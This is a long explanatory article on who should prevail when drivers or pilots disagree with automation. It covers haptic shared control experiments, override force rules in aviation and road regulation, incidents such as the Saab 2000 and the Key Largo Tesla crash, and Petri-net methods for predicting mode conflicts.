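Haptic shared control had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the arrangements was not statistically reliable. The clear result is the 19 collisions that happened when the automation took over to avoid something the driver could not see. The drivers still had their hands on the wheel and felt the motor's force without knowing what it was for, so some may have resisted a sudden swerve that seemed to have no reason.

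Shared control did no better than the button when only the driver could see the obstacle, which is the case that matters most for catching the machine's mistakes. Across all the obstacles they avoided, drivers began to swerve about 0.9 metres earlier with shared control than with the autopilot, or less than a tenth of a second at that speed. They had been told that the automation would miss two of the obstacles they could see, so they had good reason to watch for them.

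The automation in this experiment could have produced the kind of growing contest described earlier, because its torque increased the longer an error lasted. The researchers limited this in two ways. The software planned a new path every 0.3 seconds from the wheel's current position, so the plan adapted to the driver's steering. It also cleared the accumulated error whenever the wheel had matched the planned angle for five readings in a row.

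De Winter and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the difference was larger. A simulated sensor failed without warning just before a curve, leaving the drivers to steer by themselves. Those who had been sharing control through the wheel stayed in their lane, while all of those who had been supervising the automation drove off the road. Drivers who share control already have their hands on the wheel and are making small corrections, so they can feel the guidance disappear and need to do less to take over.

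The most recent direct comparison is *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road. In every automated run, the system steered towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect. Each person drove four runs in which both the driver and the system could turn the wheel, and four in which the motor gave way completely once the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres. The automation regained control gradually after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

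Drivers responded sooner when they shared control with the automation than when they took turns with it. Their peak force was also lower, and the minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer. The difference in response time was large, but the researchers measured it differently in the two arrangements. In both, they started timing when the automation began to steer towards the motorcyclist. They stopped when the driver's torque first opposed the motor's with sharing, and when the driver gained authority with turn-taking. The longer time to collision is better evidence that sharing helped, because it was measured the same way in both.

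George and colleagues expected the driver's and motor's torques to oppose each other less when control was shared, but found no clear difference. Drivers who were sharing control tended to feel more in control in the runs with more opposition. This was an exploratory finding among many comparisons, but it is a reason not to treat all resistance as a fault, since a driver who overpowers the motor learns that she can. The researchers regard their results as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating such systems, and they deliberately used simple versions of both systems. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated run, so they had little chance to become complacent.

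### Is it better to share or to take turns?

In a published debate with De Winter and Petermeijer, Abbink argues for sharing control because the driver remains responsible whenever the automation reaches its limits. A driver who only supervises loses track of what the automation is doing, gets out of practice and has to take over suddenly. Sharing the wheel lets her feel continuously what the automation would do and correct it without switching it off. Abbink expects her to notice its weaknesses sooner and to trust it neither too much nor too little. He and his co-authors had been more cautious in 2011, when they acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that felt guidance preserved skills or made automation errors easier to catch.

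De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the middle of the lane with guidance and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h compared with 106, which could cancel out the gain in safety. Reducing the torque above a set speed prevented the increase in speed. He argues that if precise lane-keeping is the aim, a machine can do it better without a person.

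He also expects conflicts to annoy people. If the driver wants to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, she has to push against it, and no system can predict her intentions perfectly. In a study of cars already on sale, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the lane-keeping was uncomfortable. A driver who switches the system off gets no benefit from it. The Delft researchers had tried to reduce these conflicts by letting the driver's push, or her turn signal, move the guidance to the next lane. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers felt this as pushing the car over a small hill and could change lanes with little effort.

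Petermeijer, the moderator, adds that taking turns can be annoying too. In a test-track experiment, he and his colleagues used the same software for both arrangements and had it steer a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers who were taking turns with the automation took over, which switched it off. Drivers who were sharing control could steer further away from the parked car but felt the motor pushing back. The drivers preferred sharing, at least in that situation.

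The two sides also disagree about how guidance affects drivers' skills. Abbink expects constant involvement to keep those skills from fading. De Winter cites research on how people learn movements, which often finds that physical guidance doesn't help them learn and may hinder them, because they come to depend on it. It is uncertain whether this applies to experienced drivers, and De Winter doesn't accept that the other side has more evidence than he does. Researchers are still exploring guidance as a teaching method. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), for example, describes an experiment in which 48 people drove a simulated race car with a system designed to teach advanced driving through the wheel.

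De Winter's strongest argument is about emergencies. He uses the collision rates from Bhardwaj and colleagues' emergency-steering experiment, in which 48 drivers had either a decoupled wheel, a stiff shared wheel or a light shared wheel. He treats the decoupled wheel as traded control and supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Per 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions with the decoupled wheel, 55 with the stiff one and 228 with the light one. He adds that the decoupled wheel would still be safest if the automation were right only 75% of the time.

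That is correct, but only by a small margin. Calculations from the same data give 250, 254 and 264 collisions at 75%, and both shared wheels do better below about 73%. The rates for wrong steering come from only eight drivers per group, so one more or one fewer collision would change these figures considerably.

The calculation also counts errors only during emergencies. In the experiment, the automation made its dangerous swerves when there was nothing to avoid, and a real car spends nearly all its time in that situation. The comparison should therefore use the number of false swerves for each genuine emergency, including false swerves on an empty road. On these data, decoupling is safer as long as there are fewer than about three false swerves for every eight genuine emergencies. A good system should easily achieve that, which favours de Winter's position for emergency manoeuvres. Abbink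 doesn't dispute that emergency systems save lives, but he excludes them from the comparison because they act only at the last moment, when a person could no longer respond. De Winter objects that this excludes the best example of traded control from the debate.

Petermeijer accepts that sharing control keeps a driver's hands busy, but sees little evidence that it keeps the driver's attention on the road. After months with a reliable system, a driver might hold the wheel and follow its torque while thinking about something else. The experiments described here lasted only an hour or two, which is too short to test this, and participants often knew that the automation would make mistakes.

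The three authors agree in the end that the choice between sharing control and taking turns depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the automation can give. If it can detect its limits well in advance, as on a quiet motorway, the driver has time to take over and turn-taking works well. In a city she may have a second or less, and the automation often can't predict that she will be needed, so her hands should already be on the wheel. This part of their conclusion is still a hypothesis. They plotted the performance of shared, traded and manual control against complexity, but the shapes of the curves are their own estimates.

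## Who should yield when the person and the machine disagree?

Whether a driver and an automated system share the wheel or take turns, there has to be a rule for whose command prevails when they disagree. Designers mainly choose among four rules, and one vehicle often combines several.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person always prevails | Cruise control gives way when the driver presses the accelerator | The person may be mistaken, distracted or unconscious |
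| The machine disengages above a force threshold | An autopilot disconnects when a pilot pushes the column hard | An accidental push can disengage it, and a lighter deliberate push may not |
| The machine prevails near a hazard | A fighter aircraft pulls up by itself before it hits the ground | The machine may be wrong about the hazard |
| Authority shifts gradually | A steering motor softens when the driver's arms stiffen | The same push has different effects at different times |

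The traditional rule is that the machine should yield to the person. The US regulation for large helicopters, *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that one pilot can overpower the autopilot and that each pilot can disengage it. But an autopilot can keep working while a pilot overpowers it. *Overpowering Autopilot Servos*, guidance from the autopilot manufacturer Garmin, warns that even light pressure on the pitch control can cause the automatic trim to move the aircraft out of trim, eventually running to its stop. The pilot then needs more force than expected after switching the autopilot off. Garmin therefore tells pilots not to press on the controls while the autopilot is engaged.

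### How hard should a person have to push?

A force threshold treats a hard push as a decision to take over. It is difficult to set because some accidental pushes are harder than some deliberate ones. Suppose that accidental bumps on a control column average 5 kilograms of force, with a standard deviation of 3, and that deliberate pushes average 20, with a standard deviation of 6. If both follow a bell curve, three possible thresholds give these results:

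| Threshold | Accidental bumps that disengage the autopilot | Deliberate pushes that fail to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 16% | 2.3% |
| 11 kg | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 14 kg | 0.1% | 16% |

The figures are invented, but any overlap forces the same trade-off. The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does, and designers can change that. Eastern 401 and Aeroflot 593 show how dangerous it is when light pressure removes part of the automatic control and nobody notices. A clear warning makes that mistake less dangerous, so the threshold can be lower. At Nagoya, the danger was that the stabiliser moved against the pilot while the autopilot stayed engaged. If the automatic trim stops whenever a pilot pushes against it, a push below the threshold does much less harm.

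### What the aviation rules require

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the current US requirements for new airliner designs and significant changes to existing ones. "Flight guidance system" covers the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and the steering cues on the pilots' displays. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed matching rules in *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), which traces the effort to an FAA study that followed the Nagoya accident.

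The rule is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The text in force in June 2026 dates from 2006. It requires quick-disengagement controls for the autopilot on both control wheels and for the automatic thrust on the thrust levers. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The system must show its current mode and any mode transitions, and the position of a selector switch is not an acceptable indication.

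Under the rule, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew overrides it by applying force to the controls. The same condition applies to automatic thrust, and pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force. The rule gives no figure for how much force should disengage an autopilot.

The FAA's compliance guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), gives the figure. It defines an override as an action intended to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it. A "significant" force should disengage the autopilot, but a pilot gently bumping the column while getting into the seat should not. On some aircraft, the FAA has found a force of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) significant outside the approach. It has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid unwanted disconnections. Crews had fought the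 Airbus autopilots in these same phases.

The circular also covers pushes too light to disengage the autopilot. The automatic trim should not run against the pilot so far that the aircraft would move unacceptably once the autopilot is off. Some autopilots do not disengage however hard the pilot pushes, and for these a long push must not become hazardous, even if the pilot suddenly lets go. The 2014 text allowed manufacturers to mitigate that hazard with an alert and a crew procedure.

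### The dispute over the Saab 2000

On 15 December 2014, the crew of a Saab 2000, a twin-propeller airliner, gave up an approach to Sumburgh in Shetland because of the weather, and lightning struck the aircraft. The commander pulled the nose up, but the aircraft did not respond as he expected. According to the *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document* from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the pilots did not realise that the autopilot was still on. It was trimming nose-down to return to its selected altitude. After reaching 4,000 feet, the aircraft pitched to 19° nose-down, exceeded its maximum operating speed by 80 knots and descended at up to 9,500 feet a minute. It began to climb again at 1,100 feet above the sea.

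On the Saab, neither force on the column nor the trim switch disconnected the autopilot. In 2016 the AAIB asked the American and European regulators to accept only autopilots that disengage under a significant override force and do not trim against the crew. The FAA replied that it knew of no other large airliner that lacked all three of the usual protections, which are disengagement by force, disengagement by the trim switch, and a cutout that detects the pilot's opposing input. In 2017 the FAA declined to require disengagement by force, partly because older designs might not be able to accommodate it.

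In May 2021 EASA told the AAIB that it had amended its guidance to say that trim should not oppose the crew in a way that causes unacceptable motion. But the amended text still allowed an alert and a procedure instead, because some autopilots have no force sensors. For those, the manufacturer must show that the alert attracts attention and comes while the crew can still recover safely. The AAIB rated this response "Not Adequate", arguing that the Saab incident had shown that alerts and procedures do not overcome a pilot's instinctive reaction to a control that behaves unexpectedly.

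The experiments on missed alarms support the AAIB's position, since a pilot struggling to control an aircraft is less likely to hear an alarm. The counterargument is cost. EASA judged force-based disengagement disproportionate for the Saab, although it issued a separate airworthiness directive for the type in 2018. In February 2022 the British regulator ordered a change to the BAe 146, another airliner, so that its trim switch would disconnect the autopilot.

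In June 2024 the FAA told the AAIB that it had adopted the recommendation in the final version of its revised circular, which it had not yet published. The AAIB kept the matter open until it could read the wording. The FAA's listing, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, now includes that revision.

### What the road rules require

Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, which limits the force needed to override a lane-keeping system to 50 newtons at the rim of the wheel, about the weight of 5 kilograms. The system must give a visual warning once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 15 seconds and add an audible warning by 30 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch off within another 30 seconds and sound an alarm as it does so.

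A force of 50 newtons on the rim of an ordinary steering wheel produces a torque of about 9.5 newton metres. The stiff motor in the emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues could apply about that much, and most drivers with that motor crashed when it swerved wrongly. A driver may therefore be strong enough to override a system but fail to do so in time. Regulation 79 reduces this risk by also limiting how sharply a lane-keeping system may turn the car.

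UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist with steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible. The driver must be able to override or switch off the system at any time. The system must monitor her attention, escalate its warnings if she is not paying attention, and stop the car if she never responds. Stopping the car corrects a weakness in the older approach, whose last step was to withdraw the machine's help from a driver who had not reacted to its warnings. An amendment in force since September 2025 allows some of these systems to start manoeuvres on motorways without a request from the driver, which makes disagreements about intent more likely.

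### The Key Largo crash

The United States does not apply these UN regulations, and an American jury had to consider what a partial override means. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed, but he was also pressing the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot would. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran past a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

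McGee had overridden the speed control by pressing the accelerator, but the automatic steering stayed on. According to the evidence in the case, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. McGee testified that he had thought Autopilot would help if he made a mistake and had expected it to brake for an obstacle.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible because he had taken his eyes off the road while speeding, his foot had overridden the system, and no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers agreed that he was at fault but argued that Tesla shared the blame because the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had described the system in ways that encouraged too much trust.

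On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the award was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict does not establish that the override rule was defective, because the jury heard several complaints about Autopilot together. But under that rule, when a driver pressed the accelerator to go faster, the car also treated this as an instruction not to brake. The car kept steering itself, much as the autopilot on Aeroflot 593 kept controlling height after it had lost control of roll. The message was accurate, but it could not help a driver who was looking for his phone.

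### When the machine should prevail

The case for machine priority is strongest when the person cannot act. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness within seconds as blood drains from the head. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot passed out. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving at least ten pilots.

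The designers ranked the system's aims in an unusual order: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a pilot who meant to recover would already have begun, and the pilot can still override it. The count of lives saved comes from the organisations that bought and built the system, and it does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily. Still, there is no plausible reason to doubt that the system helps an unconscious pilot.

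Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has long argued that authority should depend on the situation. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) uses Auto-GCAS, which was not yet in service, as one example. Another is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, were still out. Inagaki thinks the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if it had retracted them automatically. Hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the machine would finish carrying out the pilot's latest decision, even though it would reverse an earlier command.

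In Inagaki's take-off example, whether the pilot or the computer should decide depends on how much time is left. If an engine fails during the take-off roll, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue if it has reached V1. Far below V1, the pilot has time to think and should decide. Very close to V1, a pilot who is unsure whether the engine has failed may hesitate until neither stopping nor continuing is safe, so the computer should decide. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. Inagaki derived these conclusions from a mathematical model, so they depend on its assumptions about how reliably pilots and computers judge whether an engine has failed.

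The time available also varies between vehicles. Inagaki notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, while a car's warning may come only a few seconds before impact. He also proposes that a machine acting on its own authority in an emergency should announce its action as it acts. This preserves some mutual awareness without waiting for approval that might come too late.

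A machine may also have information that the person lacks. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems had issued coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews descended, the first because an air traffic controller had told it to. That crew could not see that the other aircraft's system was instructing its crew to descend.

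### When the machine may be misinformed

One objection to giving the machine priority is that it also has priority when it is wrong, as MCAS was on the two 737 MAX flights. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) allows for such errors. It compares a car that warns its driver with one that acts for her, when the computer can misjudge both the traffic and the driver.

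In their first case, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. The chance of preventing an accident is:

by braking = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that she is not braking)
by warning = the same product × P(she responds to the warning)

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, automatic braking prevents 94% of these accidents and a warning prevents 66%. Braking always prevents at least as many of them as a warning does, because some drivers miss or ignore a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take authority is "effective and indispensable" for avoiding such accidents.

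However, their formulas treat dangerous and safe situations separately, and the overall balance depends on how common each is. If 100 of every million moments when a driver is not braking are dangerous, then with the same probabilities, automatic braking prevents about 28 more accidents than warnings do. If the computer also mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one once in 1,000 times, it brakes for no reason about 990 times, far more often than it brakes for a real danger, even if it detects nearly every danger. Braking is then the better policy only if a false stop does less than about a thirty-fifth of the harm of the accident it might prevent. If the computer makes that mistake only once in 100,000 times, there are only ten false stops, and the case for braking is much stronger.

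In a second case, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind. The machine can respond with hard protection, which ignores her steering for a while, or soft protection, which makes the wheel stiffer but still lets her turn it. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the machine is right. When it is wrong, she can still make a safe lane change under soft protection, with some extra effort, but not under hard protection. Boeing's revised MCAS resembles soft protection because pilots can always counter it with the control column.

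Drivers seem to care about this difference. Inagaki and Sheridan report earlier simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection during lane changes. They suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that prevents them from doing what they want. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so the drivers' reluctance was not a reaction to false alarms.

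These examples suggest that machine priority is safest when the machine has good independent evidence of the hazard, almost nobody has a legitimate reason to do what the machine prevents, the intervention is brief, and the person can stop it. Auto-GCAS comes close to meeting all these conditions, but the original MCAS did not, because it relied on a single sensor and activated repeatedly.

### Deciding by what the operator is doing

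A system can watch the person and decide case by case who should yield. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this approach with a robot that either an operator or a computer could drive. Only one drove at a time, but either could take control from the other.

An earlier controller, EMICS, compared the robot's motion with the best motion computed by a route planner, and switched control between the operator and the computer when the difference grew large. An operator who left the route to look at something therefore produced a large difference, just as a bad driver would. The computer took over, the operator took control back, and the cycle repeated.

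The new controller, HierEMICS, adds two kinds of information. A webcam tracks the operator's head to estimate whether they are looking at the control screen, and software uses the robot's position and direction to estimate where the operator wants to go. The controller then checks seven rules in order of importance and follows the first that applies. If the operator looks away while driving a moving robot, the computer takes over. If the operator is driving and seems to be exploring a place of interest, they keep control. After these checks, the controller considers how far the robot has strayed from the planned motion.

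Thirteen people with an average age of 27 drove a simulated robot through a disaster site once with each controller. They had to inspect five points along the way, and a task in which they mentally rotated objects sometimes distracted them.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 9.0 | 3.9 |
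| Switches made by the computer | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches in total | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

Ten participants had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. The differences in conflicts and switches were statistically significant, but those in time and overall workload were not. Panagopoulos and colleagues also call the difference in collisions significant, but they report a p-value of 0.23, well above their threshold of 0.05. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so they probably misplaced a decimal point.

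The experiment supports the idea that a machine causes fewer conflicts when it has some information about the person's purpose. But the operator and the computer still clashed about once a minute with HierEMICS. The participants were not professional operators, and the software had advance information about which areas were worth exploring. The researchers compared HierEMICS only with its predecessor, so the results do not show whether operators would have done even better if they alone had decided when to switch.

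### Shifting authority gradually

HierEMICS hands over all control at once. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, propose a steering motor that changes its stiffness continuously while the driver holds the wheel. At each step, the controller looks a tenth of a second ahead and chooses the stiffness and damping that keep this cost low:

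cost = w₁ × (wheel's distance from the driver's angle) + w₂ × (wheel's distance from the machine's angle) + w₃ × (torque between them)

The three weights determine who should yield. When the driver's arms are stiff enough to steer safely, the model sets the weights to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so the motor ignores the machine's angle and softens to reduce the disagreement. When the driver's arms are too slack, the model sets the weights to 0, 0.8 and 0.2, so the motor stiffens and steers towards the machine's angle.

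In the main simulation, driver and machine both detect an obstacle but choose opposite ways around it. The driver aims to turn the wheel about 57 degrees one way and the machine about 52 degrees the other. If both are equally stiff, the wheel would settle only 3 degrees from straight ahead, according to the formula for two opposing springs, and the car would drive at the obstacle. If the motor softens to a tenth of the driver's stiffness, the wheel would settle 47 degrees in the driver's direction, and if the driver has only a tenth of the motor's stiffness, it would settle 42 degrees in the machine's. These two stiffness ratios are illustrative, but the published simulations show the same pattern: the two torques cancelled out when stiffness was equal and fixed, and one party clearly prevailed when stiffness was adaptive.

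The simulation involved no human drivers, left out road forces, and assumed that the machine had an accurate value for the stiffness of the driver's arms. Izadi and Ghasemi list what would still be needed for a real car, including a way to estimate that stiffness, a way to identify which set of weights applies, and tests of how quickly authority should shift.

A harder problem is that stiff arms indicate how firmly a driver is steering, not whether she is right. A startled driver may grip the wheel tightly while turning towards danger, and the motor would give way. A relaxed driver who has correctly seen that the road is clear would meet the most resistance if the machine swerved for an obstacle that wasn't there. Because authority shifts gradually, there is also no moment of handover that a light or a sound could mark. A driver who found the wheel easy to turn a minute ago can't tell how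 much authority she still has until she turns it again.

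## How can conflicts be found before a system is used?

Designers decide how authority will shift between a driver and a steering motor before anyone drives the car, so in principle they could also work out when the two will oppose each other. Traditional safety analysis gives them little help because analysts start by asking what would happen if a sensor, computer or actuator failed, and how often that is likely. But investigators found no broken part that explained the loss of control at Nagoya or on the *Manawanui*.

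Traditional analysis also relies on assumptions about the crew. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that analysts must describe how they expect pilots to respond to each failure, but the industry has no established best practice for checking those descriptions. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, to address this gap.

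Analysts can use Petri nets and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for conflicts that can occur even when every part works. With a Petri net, they model what the autopilot is doing and what the pilot believes it is doing, then search for events that would make the pilot's belief wrong. With STPA, they list the commands each party can give and identify when those commands would be dangerous.

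### One token for the autopilot, one for the pilot

A Petri net is a diagram of how a system changes state. Its circles, called places, stand for conditions such as "autopilot holding level flight". A token in a place means its condition is true. Bars, called transitions, stand for events, and arrows connect them to the places. A transition can fire only when its event occurs and every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes those tokens and adds tokens to the places the transition's outgoing arrows lead to.

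Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, use one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the pilot's belief about that state. The researchers assume that pilots are aware of their own actions, so the belief token moves when the pilot changes the mode. When the autopilot changes mode by itself, the belief token moves only if the pilot notices a signal of the change. The researchers also assume that the pilot knows how the autopilot works and what its signals mean.

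Suppose an autopilot can either hold the aircraft level or make it climb. The net has four places, two for what the autopilot is doing and two for what the pilot believes. At the start, both tokens are on "level". The transition "pilot selects climb" needs both tokens on "level" and moves them to "climb". A second transition, "speed protection starts a climb", needs and moves only the autopilot's token.

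If the speed protection acts without the pilot noticing, the autopilot's token moves to "climb" while the pilot's stays on "level". "Pilot selects climb" can no longer fire, because one of the two tokens it needs has gone and nothing in this net can bring it back. A transition that can never fire again is called dead. The button in the cockpit still works, but the model allows a joint change only when the pilot and the autopilot start from the same state, and they no longer do.

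The tokens may have separated because of a hidden transition, like the one on Aeroflot 593, or an unseen transition, which the system signalled but the pilot missed. Both look the same in the net, so the analyst has to decide beforehand which signals a pilot is likely to miss.

Software can find a dead transition from the structure of the net, without any information about what the labels mean. A person can see at once that "climb" contradicts "level", but to search for contradictory tokens, software would need a list of every contradictory pair of states, which Pizziol and colleagues consider hardly possible to write.

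### Three ways to separate the tokens

In the simplest pattern, an automatic change, the autopilot moves to a new state while the pilot believes it is still in the old one. *What the heck is it doing?* (2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a real case. In July 2011 a French research team was testing Ressac, a small uncrewed helicopter, as it flew itself to the first waypoint of its plan. It began to rain, so a safety pilot used a switch to cut off the automation and flew the helicopter by hand, intending to land. On the way he happened to pass over the waypoint.

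The flight software had no information about the position of his switch and did not represent that a person was flying. It registered that the helicopter had reached the first waypoint and advanced to the next phase of the plan. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot restored automatic flight, and the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The team did not know that the software had moved on and expected the helicopter to resume its flight to the first waypoint. They thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic.

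In the second pattern, a nullified command, the pilot changes the mode and both tokens move. A hidden transition then returns the autopilot's token to its old place, but the pilot believes the command is still in effect. Something similar happened in the Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam, when the autothrottle pulled back the thrust levers that the first officer had just pushed forward.

In the third pattern, a side effect, one action changes two things and the pilot knows about only one of them. This resembles another real case from the 2012 paper, on an MD-88 airliner. The pilot had set a target altitude, which armed a function to level the aircraft off there. Close to the target, the autopilot began to level off, and the function switched off because it had done its job. The pilot then selected a mode that climbs at a constant rate, which also cancelled the levelling-off. With nothing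 left to stop the climb, the aircraft went through its target altitude. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the function had armed, and the pilot's own selection had cancelled the levelling-off.

In the Petri net for the MD-88, the transition to holding the altitude can fire only if there is a token in either of two places, one for the armed function and one for levelling off. Both places are empty by the time the aircraft reaches its target altitude, so the transition cannot fire.

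### The test with ten pilots

To find out whether dead transitions predict real trouble, Pizziol and colleagues invented an autopilot by combining features of several existing ones. If the aircraft was level or descending and came within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot made it climb at 1,000 feet a minute to slow down. If the aircraft exceeded that speed, the autopilot disconnected. If the selected altitude and vertical speed contradicted each other, the autopilot levelled the aircraft off.

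The researchers analyzed the net and found three transitions that could become dead. They built a simulated flight around these transitions, including instructions from an air traffic controller.

| Conflict | What the pilot wanted | What the autopilot did | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-off | Stop climbing immediately, to avoid another aircraft | Climbed, because the speed was near its limit | Vertical speed shown in red |
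| Disconnection | Climb to 11,000 feet and stop there | Disconnected after a brief overspeed, so the climb continued | Indicator disappeared, and the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm |
| Descent | Descend to 5,000 feet while speeding up | Levelled off, because the speed protection called for a climb but the target was below | Message on the main flight display |

The autopilot gave a signal in all three cases, so these were unseen transitions in the strict sense. The analysis depended on the researchers' judgement that pilots would miss the signals. All three cases followed the automatic-change pattern, so the experiment did not test nullified commands or side effects.

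The ten volunteers were French defence staff with 55 to 12,000 hours of flying experience. The researchers told them to expect unusual situations and explained the autopilot until they could describe its logic from memory. In an hour of training, the volunteers also practised recovering from all three of the autopilot's unusual behaviours. The 15-minute test flight began straight afterwards.

| Conflict | Faced it | Recorded as detecting it | Stayed within the altitude limit |
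|---|---|---|---|
| Level-off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the level-off conflict by slowing the aircraft in time. Eight of the other nine climbed too close to the approaching aircraft, which could have led to a collision in real life. All eight said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the mode change or the extra height, but the researchers had recorded one of them reacting at the time. As a result, the paper reports eight pilots missing the conflict in its summary but seven in its detailed results.

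The other aircraft was 600 feet above and the required separation was 500 feet, so a pilot could drift up only 100 feet. At the autopilot's rate of climb, that takes six seconds, plus the time the aircraft needs to start climbing. This helps explain why so few pilots stayed within the limit, but not why they were still unaware of the problem after the flight.

All the pilots noticed the disconnection, but three did not manage it correctly. Half the group took 18 seconds or more to make a useful response, although pressing the autopilot button would have been enough. The aircraft was climbing at 1,500 feet a minute from about 10,700 feet, so it would have passed the limit of 11,500 feet after roughly 32 seconds. One of the three who failed took 37 seconds to respond. The other two responded within ten seconds and still overshot, so they must have gone wrong after that.

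The summary also reports that all the pilots detected the descent conflict, but one of the nine who faced it is recorded as missing it. Only one pilot said he understood what the autopilot had done, and the rest thought it had failed, even though the pilots had practised this behaviour less than an hour and a half earlier. Their answers contradict the model's assumption that pilots know the autopilot's logic, at least when two of its rules act together.

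The true failure rates are uncertain because so few pilots took part. Eight failures out of nine are compatible with a rate from about 52% to nearly 100%, and three out of ten with a rate from about 7% to 65%. The volunteers were light-aircraft pilots with less experience of automation than airline pilots, and all of them met the conflicts in the same order. But they had been trained on the exact problems they were about to face, which should have made the conflicts easier to handle, and most pilots still failed two of the three.

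A more serious weakness is that the experiment included no mode changes rated harmless in the analysis. Pizziol and colleagues counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to resolve a predicted conflict. The results show that the predicted conflicts can cause trouble, but not that they cause more trouble than other mode changes. The researchers also say their method produces no false positives, because it finds only conflicts that may remain unsolved. This claim is true almost by definition, and they accept that the method may miss other conflicts.

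They suggest three remedies for a conflict that a simulator test confirms. Designers can change the mode logic, but they have to keep automatic disconnection because no autopilot can fly an aircraft outside its safe range. They can improve the display, for example with a message that the aircraft has levelled off because its speed is too high. Airlines can train crews regularly, but how these pilots performed soon after training is a reason not to rely on training alone.

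### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA from a broader theory of accidents. The *STPA Handbook* (2018) assumes that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between parts even when no part has failed. Analysts can start using the method before a detailed design exists. The FAA has worked with EASA, NASA and other aviation bodies to evaluate it for aircraft development and certification.

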